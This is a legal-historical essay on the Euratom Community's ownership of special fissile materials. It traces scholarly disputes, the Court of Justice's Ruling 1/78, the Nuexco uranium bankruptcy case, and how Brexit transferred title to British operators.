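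**Euratom could reclaim material that leaves the Community without authorisation.** Its title would let the Commission sue whoever has the material now, even a buyer who has never dealt with Euratom, because an owner's claim follows the material. Without a title, the Commission could only punish the operator that broke the rules. This added power makes sense only if the title has some effect in private law. Domsdorf and Bouquet both accept that the title supports a claim to recover the material.

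Euratom may be unable to use it abroad, though, because Article 86 limits ownership to material under Euratom's safeguards, which apply only on the territory of the member states. Bouquet accordingly says that the Community doesn't own fuel for European reactors while the fuel is in, say, the United States. If uranium stops being Community property when it leaves, a smuggler could end the Community's title by getting the uranium across the border, and Euratom could no longer reclaim it as the owner. One could reply that nobody should be able to end the title by breaking the rules, but Mathijsen did not explain why it would survive. A foreign court might also apply its own property law.

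Bouquet also doubts that the Community owns smuggled uranium from the moment it arrives. He suggests that the uranium isn't legally "imported" until a judge has ruled on it. If he is right, the Community cannot demand the uranium as its owner while the police hold it and the case is pending.

**Nobody may seize the fuel without permission from the Court of Justice.** Mathijsen took this rule from the Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of the Community, which is meant to keep national authorities from interfering with Community property. The rule clearly covers an office building in Brussels that the Community owns and uses. Whether it covers fuel in a utility's reactor depends on whether the fuel is Community property in the same sense. Pelzer and Haedrich would have to say it is, while Ballerstedt could say the fuel belongs to the utility and has no immunity.

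Even if the fuel is immune, a bank could still attach the utility's right to use it, and Domsdorf thought creditors might be limited to that. This would also explain how operators can, as Bouquet says, offer nuclear material as security for loans. The immunity would then affect how the bank collects its money much more than how much it gets. Anyone who bought the right from the bank would still need a contract concluded by the Supply Agency, or their right to use the fuel would be in doubt.

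Mathijsen's rule also covers administrative measures, so if read literally, it would require a national safety authority to ask the Court before confiscating dangerous fuel. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this, which is a reason to read the immunity narrowly.

### Which disagreements change an outcome?

Much of the dispute is about terminology. "Book" ownership, "administrative" ownership and ownership with legal but no economic content all describe an arrangement in which the Community holds the formal title and the operator has the value. Bouquet even writes that the operator has the "title" in common language, but he means that it has all the assets and liabilities, which is compatible with the Community holding the formal title.

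The table shows where the choice of theory matters. The scholars did not answer every question, so some entries are inferences from their theories.

| Question | The Community is an ordinary owner | The Community has only a right of control | Ownership is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains if the fuel's price rises? | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Can the Community direct ordinary use just because it has title? | No, because of Article 87 | No | No |
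| Can a foreign lessor remain the owner? | Only under a special agreement | Yes | Probably |
| Can the Community sue to recover the fuel as its owner? | Yes | No, it needs another rule | Yes |
| Do creditors need the Court's leave to seize the fuel itself? | Yes | Probably not | Probably |

The theories therefore differ on unusual events, such as theft, insolvency and foreign leases, but not on everyday use. Even if Euratom is an ordinary owner, as Pelzer and Haedrich argue, it would have to respect the operator's rights under Article 87.

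Bouquet found that most scholars accept a middle position. In this view, the Community's title is part of a special system of Community law, the operator has all the economic rights and burdens, and the Community's rights are mainly public powers of control. The title also has some secondary effects in private law, on recovery, long possession and attachment by creditors. Bouquet considered the remaining questions mostly academic.

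When a country with nuclear power stations joins, the Community immediately becomes the owner of all the stations' enriched uranium. If this took a valuable asset from the power companies, they could demand costly compensation for expropriation. Bouquet, writing before ten countries joined in 2004, argued that they could not, because they kept everything of economic value.

Ownership can also be unwelcome. Spent fuel from Elk River, an American prototype reactor, went to Italy for reprocessing and was supposed to go back. In 1973 the United States decided it no longer wanted the fuel and offered to transfer ownership to the Italian operator. The Supply Agency never concluded the transfer. In a later lawsuit, the argument against the United States was that Euratom had therefore not become the owner, that the operator had neither the right to use the fuel nor the liabilities that come with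 that right, and that the United States had to take the fuel back. A court in Washington dismissed the case on political grounds in December 1999 without ruling on ownership.

The disagreement with the most money at stake was about which material the Community owns. Under Article 75, the ownership chapter doesn't apply to material that a foreign customer sends to the Community for processing and then takes back. Suppose a Japanese utility sends natural uranium to a European plant for enrichment. Some member states regarded this as processing, since the customer owns the uranium throughout and pays only for a service, and they objected that the customer would otherwise lose its property to Euratom. The Commission regarded enrichment as production, because it more than doubles the uranium's value and turns source material into special fissile material. On this view, the Community owns the enriched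 uranium, and the customer needs the Commission's permission to take it home.

The member states' objection assumes that the Community's title excludes every other owner. If Mathijsen was right about leasing, the Japanese utility could remain an owner alongside the Community, and the objection would be much weaker. The utility would still need permission for the export. The question of enrichment eventually reached the Court of Justice in the litigation over the uranium trader Nuexco.

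### Vassanelli's defence of central ownership

Vassanelli was more interested in whether the Community should own the material than in what to call its title. He feared that if each government owned the material on its territory, national rivalry would delay a common nuclear industry. He thought ownership by users would delay it even more. In both cases, countries that started with little or no nuclear material might fall behind. He also argued that the United States, Britain and other nuclear powers would share materials and knowledge more readily with one organised body than with separate European countries.

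He thought that Community ownership placed no extra burden on operators, since it only prevented them from using material in ways the Treaty already forbade. This is a good answer to the complaint that central ownership is oppressive, but it weakens the rest of his case, because if ownership adds nothing to the Treaty's other prohibitions, those prohibitions would protect the common industry just as well without it.

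His argument about fairness has a similar weakness. A country without enriched uranium needs a supplier, and the Supply Agency's powers meet that need whoever owns the material. American law at the time showed that supply can be separated from ownership. Brush pointed out in *Permanence of Powers* (1973) that private companies in the United States could arrange supplies of nuclear material among themselves in 1958, even though the government held the title.

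The argument about foreign partners was stronger historically, because the United States had wanted Euratom to have an owner's authority. But Congress allowed private ownership of such material in 1964, five years before Vassanelli published his defence. By then the United States could hardly insist that Europe keep a system it had given up itself.

### Do the ownership rules have a lower rank?

Paul Reuter, a Paris law professor who advised the French foreign ministry, concluded in *Juridical and Institutional Aspects of the European Regional Communities* (1961) that the drafters had put the few parts of the Treaty with a simplified amendment procedure, including the ownership chapter, in "a lower class". He contrasted them with the treaty for the European Coal and Steel Community, which gave special protection to the principles of its common market and the balance between its institutions.

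Reuter was right about the procedure, but this lower rank doesn't make the rules less binding. France tested the point on the supply chapter, which also has a simplified amendment procedure. The Council was supposed to confirm or replace that chapter after seven years and did neither, so France treated it as lapsed and bought nuclear material abroad without going through the Agency. In 1971 the Court of Justice ruled against France and held that the chapter remained in force. The ownership chapter has no seven-year clause, so it is even harder to argue that it has expired.

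Reuter also wrote that the lower class consisted particularly of technical rules. The heads of government had to settle this article in person, so that is an odd description of it. It seems more likely that the governments wanted a way to revisit a compromise that some of them disliked. They did not use it even after the United States changed its policy in 1964.

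## What did the Court of Justice say the title is for?

The Court of Justice took up the Community's title in 1978, after scholars had argued about it for about twenty years. The case was about who should sign a treaty, so the Court could explain why the Community owned the fuel without having to say what the owner may require of an operator.

### Belgium's question

In October 1977 governments began negotiating a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Physical protection means the guards, fences, vaults and escorts that keep thieves and saboteurs away. The draft set minimum levels of protection for each category of material and required states to help recover stolen material and to treat theft and sabotage as crimes. It had no clause that would let an organisation like Euratom, rather than a state, join.

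Belgium wanted to know whether it could join without the Community. Under Article 103 of the Euratom Treaty, a member state must show the Commission any draft agreement with outsiders on matters the Treaty covers. The Commission then has a month to object to clauses that would hinder the Treaty's application. If it objects, the state may not conclude the agreement until it has satisfied the objections or complied with a ruling from the Court, which must decide urgently. Belgium applied to the Court on 7 June 1978, and the Court answered on 14 November with Ruling 1/78, which appears in Latvian translation as the European Court of Justice's *Nolēmums 1/78* (1978).

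None of Belgium's five questions mentioned ownership. Three were about supply and the free movement of nuclear materials, and two were about whether the Community had to take part and how it would carry out its obligations if it did. The Commission and the Council had hardly discussed ownership when they debated the draft. The Commission brought it up after the case reached the Court.

### Supply and safeguards

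The Court dealt with the supply rules first. The draft convention laid down conditions for importing, exporting, storing and transporting the materials that the Supply Agency contracts for. The Court held that the member states would intrude on the Community's powers, and so hinder the application of the Treaty, if they accepted those conditions on their own.

The Court then read "safeguards" broadly enough to include physical protection, which was disputed. It reasoned that the Treaty requires the Community to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its intended purpose, however the diversion happens. On the narrower reading, safeguards only check that the holder uses the material for the purpose the holder has declared, so they do not cover theft by outsiders. The Court conceded that such dangers had seemed less real to the negotiators in the 1950s. It added that there would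 be a conflict even on the narrow reading, because separate national protective measures could interfere with the Commission's central supervision of users and with its duty to honour promises made to foreign suppliers.

### What the Court said about ownership

The European Court of Justice devoted seven of the 36 paragraphs in its ruling, 24 to 30, to the ownership chapter. It called the chapter directly relevant, recalled that ownership had been one of the main subjects of the negotiations, and set out the compromise in Articles 86 and 87. In paragraph 26 it declined to draw the boundary between the Community's powers as owner and the operators' right of use and consumption, which it didn't need to do to answer Belgium.

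In paragraph 27, the Court held that however operators use the material, the Community retains the exclusive advantages that make up the essential content of ownership and, ultimately, the right of disposal. According to the Court, the right of disposal is the idea underlying the supply system.

Operators are free to burn the fuel, which disposes of it in the ordinary sense, so the Court's statement makes more sense if "disposal" means deciding who may have the material next. The Supply Agency does roughly that when it concludes contracts. On this reading, a utility can use up the fissile material in its own reactor but cannot decide by itself to transfer it to another company.

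In the same paragraph, the Court explained why one body should own material that many others use. The Treaty gives many holders the right to use the material, so that they can exploit it economically, and gives ownership to a single public institution. The Court concluded that only the Community could, within its field, protect the general interest in managing nuclear materials. It also noted that Article 87 makes operators' rights subject to their obligations under the Treaty.

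The Court's most far-reaching claim, in paragraph 28, is that when a new need arises in the general interest, it is mainly for the owner of the material to meet it. The Court said the Community was given ownership partly to prevent gaps in the law when such needs appear. Ownership therefore empowers the Community to deal coherently with unforeseen situations. Organised theft of nuclear material was a new risk and the draft convention was a response to it, so the Community had a part to play as owner of the material that needed protecting.

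The conference secretariat had made nearly the same argument for Community ownership in its note of January 1957, which the Court did not cite.

In paragraph 29 the Court accepted the Commission's view that the system of ownership is closely tied to the supply and safeguards systems and is their legal foundation. The Treaty had given the Community a strong position so that it could carry out its task fully, and the Community was entitled to join a convention that would strengthen the protection of materials it owned, in the sense of ownership the Court had already described.

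In paragraph 30, however, the Court noted that the draft convention also protected nuclear installations against sabotage, and that Article 91 generally leaves ownership of installations to national law. The convention therefore covered some things whose ownership was a Community matter and others, such as an ordinary power station, whose ownership was a national one.

### The ruling and the convention

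Because the subject fell partly to the Community and partly to the member states, the Court decided that they should join together. It ruled that member states may take part in such a convention only if the Community is also a party, to the extent of its own powers. It also ruled that the Community must carry out its obligations through its own institutions, according to the division of powers between it and the member states. Criminal prosecution and extradition stayed with the states.

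The British government was unsure what the ruling would change. In December 1978 the MP David Stoddart asked how it would affect the ownership and movement of fissile materials in Britain and the security of nuclear sites, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. In January the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that Britain had a clear responsibility to protect nuclear material on its territory, and that the ruling meant the Community had to be associated with the states in accepting the convention. He added that the Commission's exact role had yet to be determined (Hansard, 1979). In July his successor, David Howell, was still considering the ruling, which he said raised complex issues.

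The negotiators in Vienna had to decide how Euratom, which is not a state, could join the convention. By early 1979, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reported, completing the convention depended on settling this question. In September the Commission proposed a clause that would let Euratom join alongside its members, but an informal meeting failed to agree on the terms. Negotiators reached a final compromise in October, after what the European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) calls extensive bargaining. The compromise opened the convention to international organisations that were set up by sovereign states and had the necessary powers, and it required each organisation to declare which articles did not apply to it. The negotiators also had to rewrite the clause on disputes, because the International Court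 of Justice does not accept Euratom as a party.

By then the convention was narrower than the one the Court had examined. Its rules on levels of protection covered only international transport. For civil material that a country used, stored or moved at home, the convention preserved the state's sovereign rights apart from a few express commitments, mainly on recovering stolen material and punishing thieves. So the title gained the Community a part in the negotiations, but the governments negotiating kept control of most everyday protection.

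The Commission wanted the Community and the member states to deposit their approvals on the same day, which meant waiting for the slowest. Euratom signed in June 1980 and became a party in 1991, nearly thirteen years after the ruling.

### Did the Community need the title to win?

Belgium would probably have got the same answer without paragraphs 24 to 30. By the end of paragraph 18 the Court had already found that the member states would hinder the application of the Treaty if they accepted the convention's rules on transport and storage alone. Its findings on safeguards supported the same conclusion.

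Paragraph 32 also contains an argument that is not specific to nuclear fuel. The Community would have to respect the convention in its own work, but member states cannot impose obligations on the Community in a field where they have transferred their powers to it. The Community therefore had to accept the obligations itself. This would be true even if the utilities owned all the uranium. The English law report of the case, the European Court of Justice's *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), indexes it under the power to conclude treaties.

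If the Community had owned the fuel but had no powers over supply or safeguards, its position would have been much closer to that of a museum when governments make a treaty about stolen paintings. The museum may own some of the paintings and want them back, but nobody thinks it has to sign the treaty, because it has no public powers over thieves, borders or shipments, which are what such a treaty is about. The Court avoided this difficulty by treating the title as a public office from the start, which is close to Mathijsen's "administrative" ownership. But its reasoning then depends a good deal on the public powers that come with the title.

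The final convention gives some support to this view. It counts natural uranium as nuclear material unless it is still in ore or ore residue, whereas the core definition in the draft before the Court covered only plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The Community doesn't own natural uranium, so when it joined the convention, it could rely on its supply and safeguards powers for that material but not on its title.

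The claim that ownership is the legal foundation of the powers is also hard to accept, at least as history, because the negotiators drafted the powers first.

These points don't make paragraph 28 wrong, since a court can give more reasons than it needs. The claim that ownership fills gaps would matter in a case where the other grounds failed. They did not fail in 1978, so the Court never had to decide how much the claim could support on its own.

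### Who decides what nobody foresaw?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on the same idea of gaps. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) starts from the premise that people cannot write a contract for everything that might happen. A contract can list some rights over an asset in advance, such as the right to use a machine on weekdays. The rest are residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart define the owner as the party that holds these rights.

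Grossman and Hart's main question was who should hold the residual rights. Suppose a utility could spend €30 million adapting its reactor to a new kind of fuel that no rule or contract mentions, and would earn €50 million from doing so. If the utility decides how it uses fuel, it invests and makes a profit of €20 million. Now suppose another body can refuse permission after the utility has spent the money. The utility then has to bargain for consent, and if the two sides split the €50 million evenly, it gets €25 million, which is less than it spent. A utility that expects this will not invest. In Grossman and Hart's model, giving one side the residual rights strengthens its incentive to invest and weakens the other side's, so the rights should go to the side whose investment matters more.

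Neither the drafters of the Treaty nor the Court used this theory, which appeared eight years after the ruling. But it gives a clearer way to interpret what they did than asking who the "real" owner is. The power to decide matters that no existing rule or contract settles can be called residual authority. Grossman and Hart would call a party that holds all of it the owner. As the Court read them, Articles 86 and 87 of the Euratom Treaty seem to split this authority by subject, so that operators make the final decision on unforeseen questions of everyday use, while the Community has the first claim to act on unforeseen questions of public interest, such as a new kind of threat.

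The operators' half of the split, the unlimited right of use, fits the theory well. Utilities and fuel companies pay for the reactors and plants, and they would have had good reason to hesitate to invest if the Commission could hold up each new use of the fuel. The right of use largely removes that risk.

The Community's half fits less well, because it isn't about investment or profit. The better reason for giving the Community this authority is that stolen plutonium would endanger people who take no part in contracts between utilities and their suppliers, so somebody has to decide on their behalf. This is close to what the Court said about the general interest, but it doesn't explain why the deciding body should have to own the fuel, since parliaments regulate cars, medicines and dynamite without owning them.

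The German Federal Constitutional Court had shown this in a decision of August 1978, three months before Ruling 1/78. The case concerned the licence for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce plutonium, at Kalkar. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary, the judges held that the authorities could refuse a licence if special and unforeseen circumstances made this necessary. They justified this wide discretion by the special position of nuclear law, and gave Article 86 as an example of that position. However, the power to refuse came from the German Atomic Energy Act, and Germany could use it without owning the fuel.

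The split also leaves unclear where the boundary lies. A company might want to move plutonium in a new type of lorry that is cheaper but easier to hijack. That is both an everyday business decision and a matter of public danger. The company would cite Article 87, and the Commission would cite paragraph 28. To decide which prevails, the Court would have had to draw the boundary that it declined to draw in paragraph 26.

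Even if the Commission won that argument, it probably could not forbid the lorry just by telephoning the company as the owner's representative. When the Court discussed how the Community would carry out the convention, it looked to the Treaty's provisions, the convention itself, which would become part of Community law, and the implementing powers that the Commission could receive. So the Community would still act by making or applying a rule. The title seems to settle whether the Community or the member states make that rule when a new danger appears. The case came to the Court because of a dispute between the Community and the member states, and operators were not parties to it.

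The Treaty also has its own procedures for filling gaps in Article 90, on ownership; Article 85, which lets the Council adapt the way safeguards work; and Article 203, which lets the Council take measures that the Treaty's objectives require but for which the Treaty gives no power. All three require unanimity. The Court mentioned none of them in its discussion of ownership. If the Community could meet any new need because it owned the fuel, a government that would have used its veto under these articles could find it less effective than expected.

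The Court might have replied that the procedures hardly work. Handrlica (2018), in *The Splendid Durability of the Provisional*, found that governments and institutions had tried several times since the 1960s to use the Treaty's amendment and adjustment clauses, and had failed each time. A power that depends on unanimity is of little use against an urgent threat. In practice, though, the Community still depended on its member states despite paragraph 28. The Commission negotiated in Vienna under directives from the Council. Under Article 102, an agreement that the Community concludes jointly with member states takes effect for the Community only after every member state concerned has completed its national procedures.

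### The ownership argument after 1978

Some governments continued to treat protection against theft as their own responsibility. In 1979 France introduced a bill to require national authorisation for the custody, trade, transport and use of nuclear materials. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, one of the government's reasons was that Euratom's controls did not seem suited to preventing theft. The bill didn't necessarily contradict Ruling 1/78, which left states to make the implementing rules that fell outside the Community's tasks. But a French company would have looked to its own government for physical security requirements, such as the thickness of a vault door.

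The Court later cited Ruling 1/78 for a duty that does not depend on ownership. Opinion 2/91, on a labour convention about chemicals at work, and Opinion 1/94, on the agreements that created the World Trade Organization, both cite the ruling's closing paragraphs, which require the Community and its members to cooperate closely when a treaty falls partly within the powers of each.

In 2002 the Court again considered the Community's nuclear powers, in a case about the international convention on the safety of nuclear power stations. When Euratom joined the convention, the Council had declared that the Community was competent only for radiation protection and emergency preparedness, leaving out matters such as the siting and operation of reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Court annulled part of that declaration because it found the separation between protecting public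 health and the safety of radiation sources artificial.

The title could not have helped the Commission much there, because it does not cover reactors. The health and safety chapter has no such limit. After the Court interpreted that chapter broadly, as Handrlica describes, the Community began to legislate on nuclear safety. It now sets binding standards for installations it does not own.

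## What happened to the title in a bankruptcy and at Brexit?

Nobody in the 1978 case stood to gain or lose any uranium. But in 2004 a German appeal court asked the Court of Justice for help with a stock of enriched uranium claimed by a Brazilian state company, a Swiss bank and a Texan electricity company. Later, when Britain left Euratom, negotiators had to decide what would happen to the Community's title to all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country.

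### The Nuexco bankruptcies

Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), which supplies fuel for Brazil's nuclear power stations, had a long-standing contract with the European enrichment company Urenco. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Urenco delivered enriched uranium to INB in 1984. INB left it in Germany and hired Siemens to store it, first at Hanau and later at Lingen.

In 1993 INB decided to earn money from this stock by supplying American power stations through the Swiss company Nuexco Exchange, part of a uranium trading group. INB would transfer ownership of the uranium to a buyer, who would pay a royalty and later return a similar batch. The trade called this leasing, but a company that leases out a car still owns it and gets the same car back, whereas INB was giving up its uranium in exchange for a promise of equivalent uranium.

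That difference matters a great deal when the other side goes bankrupt. Suppose, with invented figures, that INB hands over $10 million of uranium to a trader that then fails and can pay creditors only 20 percent of what it owes. If INB still owns the uranium, it can take all of it back. If it only has a promise, it is one of many creditors and gets $2 million.

Under an earlier deal, the Swiss bank UBS also had a potential claim on all of Nuexco's goods and any revenue from them. The European Court of Justice's notice of the case describes a loan secured by a pledge on the uranium, so the lender could recover the debt from the uranium if the borrower defaulted. In 1992, the group's American company, Nuexco Trading Corporation of Denver, had also made a supply-and-return deal with Texas Utilities, which ran a nuclear power station.

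The Denver company went bankrupt in 1995, and bankruptcy proceedings against the Swiss company began a little more than a year later. INB claimed that it still owned the uranium, but UBS and Texas Utilities each claimed it as well.

### INB's argument from the Euratom Treaty

The regional court in Osnabrück ruled against INB, which appealed to the higher regional court in Oldenburg, relying on the Euratom Treaty. INB argued that the uranium was subject to Community control because Urenco had enriched it inside the Community, so nobody could transfer it abroad without the Commission's permission. Since nobody had asked for permission, INB argued, the transfer was void and neither Nuexco nor its bank had ever become the owner.

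As Nuclear Engineering International pointed out, INB was in effect arguing that it had kept control of the uranium by failing to ask the Commission for approval. The argument had some legal basis, since the law often treats a contract that lacks a compulsory approval as void, whoever was at fault. But accepting it would have given every uranium trader a way out of a deal that had gone badly.

The argument also created a problem for INB, because if the Community owned the uranium, INB did not, at least not in the ordinary sense. INB could win on this basis only if it had some other right in the uranium that was enforceable against UBS and Texas Utilities.

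The Oldenburg court sent eleven questions to the European Court of Justice. Most were about supply contracts, but questions 7 and 9 were about ownership. The questions appear in English on a Bulgarian case-law site's page for Advocate General Poiares Maduro's opinion, *Дело C-123/04* (2006).

Question 7 was whether "production" in Article 86 includes enrichment. The German text, in gesetze.legal's *Artikel 86 EAGVtr*, covers special fissile materials that somebody has "erzeugt oder eingeführt" (produced or imported). INB had supplied Urenco with source material, which the Community does not own. The uranium became special fissile material only inside Urenco's plant, so nobody had imported it as such, and the Community could own it only if Urenco's enrichment counted as production.

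In Question 9, the German court asked whether anyone can acquire and transfer ordinary title, under the German Civil Code, to material that already belongs to the Community. It also asked whether the operator's right of use and consumption under Article 87 is itself a form of property, or something close to it, that exists alongside the property rights in German law. Ballerstedt, Pelzer, Mathijsen and others had disagreed about this since the Treaty was new.

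If ordinary title could exist alongside the Community's, the German judges could have treated the uranium like any other commodity and asked whether INB had validly sold it and whether Nuexco could pledge it. If ordinary title was impossible but the right of use was a kind of property, none of the companies could have owned the uranium, and they would have been competing for the right to use it. That might not have changed much, because nearly all the value lies in that right.

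A "no" to both parts would have been the worst outcome for everyone in the courtroom. Each company would then have had only contractual claims, mainly against bankrupt traders, and it is hard to see what UBS's pledge could have covered. The bank could hardly have discovered this by inspecting the uranium, because Community ownership is automatic and involves no sale document or delivery that could warn a lender.

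### The Court's answer

Miguel Poiares Maduro, the Advocate General, gave his opinion on the case on 6 April 2006. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who is not one of its judges and who publishes an opinion before they decide an important case. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Maduro advised that a foreign company does not become a Euratom "undertaking" just because it buys enrichment from a European company or stores uranium with one. He also accepted that enrichment could count as "processing" under Article 75. The customer need not get back the same uranium it sent, as long as the quantity and quality correspond.

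The Grand Chamber of the Court agreed with him on 12 September 2006. Its formal ruling, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006), has five points:

1. "Processing" in Article 75 includes enrichment.
2. A foreign company does not become an undertaking under the Treaty by supplying uranium to a European company for enrichment, buying enriched uranium from it, or storing uranium with it.
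3. The returned material only has to match the original in quality and quantity. It does not matter if the enrichment company became the owner of the raw uranium on delivery and had to transfer title to the enriched uranium back to the customer.
4. Buying or selling enriched uranium that is stored in the Community does not make a foreign company an undertaking either.
5. Article 73, which requires the Commission's consent to certain agreements with outsiders, does not apply when all the parties come from outside the Community.

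These points answer questions 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11. The ruling contains no answer to question 7 or question 9.

The likely reason is that the Court no longer needed one. Once enrichment counted as processing, Article 75 could exclude INB's uranium from the ownership chapter as a foreign customer's material. The Community would then never have owned the uranium, and there would be no Community title for German property law to coexist with.

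This settled the old dispute between the Commission and some member states in the states' favour, at least for foreign customers. The Commission had argued in the case that all enrichment contracts should go through the Supply Agency, according to Agence Europe's *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries not covered* (2006). The Court required the companies only to notify the Agency of such contracts.

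It did not settle whether enrichment is also "production". An activity can fall under Article 75 and still be production if that article is an exception to a rule that would otherwise apply. The question still matters in principle for a French utility that has its own natural uranium enriched in France, because the exclusion from the ownership chapter covers only foreign customers. If enrichment were not production, the Community would own far less of Europe's enriched uranium than is generally assumed.

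The ruling also makes ownership depend on contracts to a surprising degree. Two identical drums of enriched uranium could sit side by side in the store at Lingen, one for a German utility and the other for INB. The Community would own the German utility's drum but not INB's. Inspectors could check both, because Article 75 keeps the foreign customer's material under safeguards while it is in the Community. Since the customer need not get its own uranium back, only the paperwork distinguishes the two drums.

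The Court did not extend the Community's title under Article 86 to enriched uranium that foreign companies were trading out of a German warehouse, and over which a bank held a pledge. The Treaty contains an express exception for foreign customers, and extending the title to their property would have given them a reason to take their business elsewhere. The decision was still somewhat surprising, because in 1978 the Court had praised ownership as a way for the Community to deal with unforeseen situations, and this was a fairly good example of one.

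### Did INB get its uranium back?

The judgment sent the dispute back to Germany. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that INB's argument would probably fail there, because it depended on a permission that the Court had held unnecessary. INB could still have won on other grounds, for instance if title had never passed to Nuexco under the contracts or German property law.

Nuclear Engineering International later reported that INB imported about 5.7 tonnes of uranium oxide powder, enriched to 3.2 percent, in 2016 after a foreign court had ruled in its favour. This fits the Nuexco dispute, a long case abroad about enriched uranium that INB said it owned. However, neither that report nor World Nuclear News' *Brazil's INB gets approval to seek export of enriched uranium* names the case, the court or the other party, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

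If it is the same uranium, INB waited more than twenty years after the first bankruptcy for material it could not use. The powder has been stored at INB's fuel factory in Resende, and the company considers it unsuitable for making fuel there and too expensive to adapt. Brazil's nuclear regulator has authorised INB to begin the process of selling it abroad. Being recognised as the owner would then have brought INB the powder's resale value, but no fuel for its reactors.

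### How Britain's fuel changed owner

The Community turned out not to own the material in the Nuexco case, but it undoubtedly owned the very large amount of material at issue in Brexit, including the world's largest civil stock of separated plutonium.

Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it would leave both the European Union and Euratom, according to the preamble of the withdrawal agreement. It left on 31 January 2020, but the Euratom rules continued to apply until the transition period ended at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020. Until then, the Community owned the enriched uranium in British power stations, as it did in French ones.

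Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) ended the Community's ownership of special fissile materials in Britain. At the end of the transition period, title passed to the operators that held the right of use and consumption under Article 87 of the Euratom Treaty, and they kept that right.

A British power company therefore had an unlimited right to use its fuel on New Year's Eve and owned the fuel the next day. Nobody had to deliver anything or sign a separate transfer for each batch. When a country with nuclear power stations joins Euratom, ownership passes the other way.

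The British companies did not have to pay for the title either. Article 83 sets no price for the uranium and plutonium. Article 84, by contrast, required Britain to reimburse the Union for the Community's safeguards equipment in the country, which was there to monitor this material. The amount was the equipment's value in the 2020 accounts.

The simplest explanation for the missing price is that the Community had paid for the equipment but had never paid for the fuel. Article 89 had put every gain and loss in the fuel's value on the operators, so they already had everything that a buyer would pay for. The missing price alone does not show that the title was worthless, because the two sides were settling much larger sums elsewhere in the agreement, and an owner might be glad to be rid of plutonium, which is expensive to store and hard to sell. But fresh reactor fuel is plainly valuable, and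 there is no sign in Article 83 of a charge for that either.

### Losing the title and keeping the powers

Some of the material in Britain was held for operators in other countries. Suppose a German utility had sent spent fuel to Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England, and left the recovered plutonium in storage there. Until the end of 2020, the Community owned the plutonium, the utility had the right to use it, and the site's operator physically held it. Under Article 83, the utility became the owner, and the plutonium stayed at Sellafield.

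The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* still gives the Community powers over material in Britain when a member state, or a person or company established in one, has the right of use. The Community may require the holder of that right to deposit the material with the Supply Agency or in another store that the Commission supervises or can supervise. It may also conclude the contracts to supply the material to anyone in Britain or in another country outside the Community. The export notification rules in Euratom's safeguards regulation continue to apply, and the authorities of the operator's member state must authorise an export to a third country.

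The list ends with a general clause that lets the Community, though no longer the owner, exercise "any other rights" that arise from ownership under Article 86.

| Special fissile material in Britain | Owner until the end of 2020 | Owner afterwards | Who has the right of use? | What can the Community still do under Article 83? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel of a British operator | Community | British operator | British operator, before and after | Nothing |
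| Plutonium of a German utility | Community | German utility | German utility, before and after | Require its deposit, conclude supply contracts, and exercise an owner's other rights |

According to the agreement, the two operators were treated differently because the Community wanted to protect its common supply policy and its nuclear common market, including the level of safeguards on the material. Without these powers, a utility in the Community might have avoided the Supply Agency by keeping its plutonium in Britain and selling it from there.

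The final clause supports two views of the title. A single sentence in a treaty was enough to preserve an owner's rights after the ownership itself had gone, which suggests that the title adds little to the other rules. But the negotiators had already listed the powers over storage, supply and exports, and they still added whatever else ownership might include. They may have had in mind the residual authority that the Court described in 1978, or they may just have been cautious lawyers who were not sure that their list was complete. They could not have looked up what the clause preserved, because the Court had declined to draw the boundary between the Community's powers and the operators' rights.

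These powers are hard to use because the plutonium is in a country where the Commission has no inspectors of its own and cannot order a site to open its gates. The power to require a deposit refers to Article 5 of the agreement, which obliges the two sides to assist each other in good faith. The Commission may be able to order the German utility to move its plutonium, because the utility is in the Community. It would then need British cooperation to get the plutonium out of the store and on to a ship, and would probably have needed it even if Euratom had remained the owner.

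The agreement has no equivalent clause for the opposite case, in which a British company had left enriched uranium in France. Article 83 of the agreement covers only material in Britain, so the Community presumably still owns the uranium in France. The British company's right to use it is less certain, because Article 87 of the Treaty gives that right to "Member States, persons or undertakings", and the Court held in 2006 that a foreign company does not become an undertaking merely by storing uranium in the Community. The company could argue that it acquired the right properly and that nothing in the Treaty ends it, but Title IX of the agreement, which deals with Euratom, does not settle the point.

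### What Britain had to build for itself

Changing the owner took two sentences in Article 83. Replacing what Euratom *did* in Britain was much more work.

Euratom's inspectors had been checking Britain's civil nuclear material, and Britain's arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency were written on the assumption that they would continue. *BREXATOM* (2019), a research paper on Brexit's consequences for safeguards, explains that Britain, Euratom and the Agency were all parties to the main safeguards agreement, which dated from 6 September 1976. Article 81 of the withdrawal agreement required Britain to run its own safeguards regime, equivalent in effectiveness and coverage to Euratom's.

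Parliament created the necessary powers in the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already regulated safety at British nuclear sites, took on the safeguards work. It had to recruit and train inspectors and set up a system for collecting operators' accounts of nuclear material. Britain also signed new safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency that did not involve Euratom.

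Article 80 made Britain solely responsible for ensuring that nuclear material on its territory is handled in line with the international treaties on safety, safeguards, non-proliferation and physical protection. This responsibility covers enriched uranium and plutonium. It also covers ores and source materials, even though the Community had never owned them and so had no title to transfer.

Some of the goods covered by promises to foreign suppliers were now in Britain, which had left Euratom. Article 82 required Britain to honour those promises or work out other arrangements with the supplier country. Britain and Euratom also concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement. Its preamble, in the Council of the EU's version, refers to the Euratom provisions of the withdrawal agreement.

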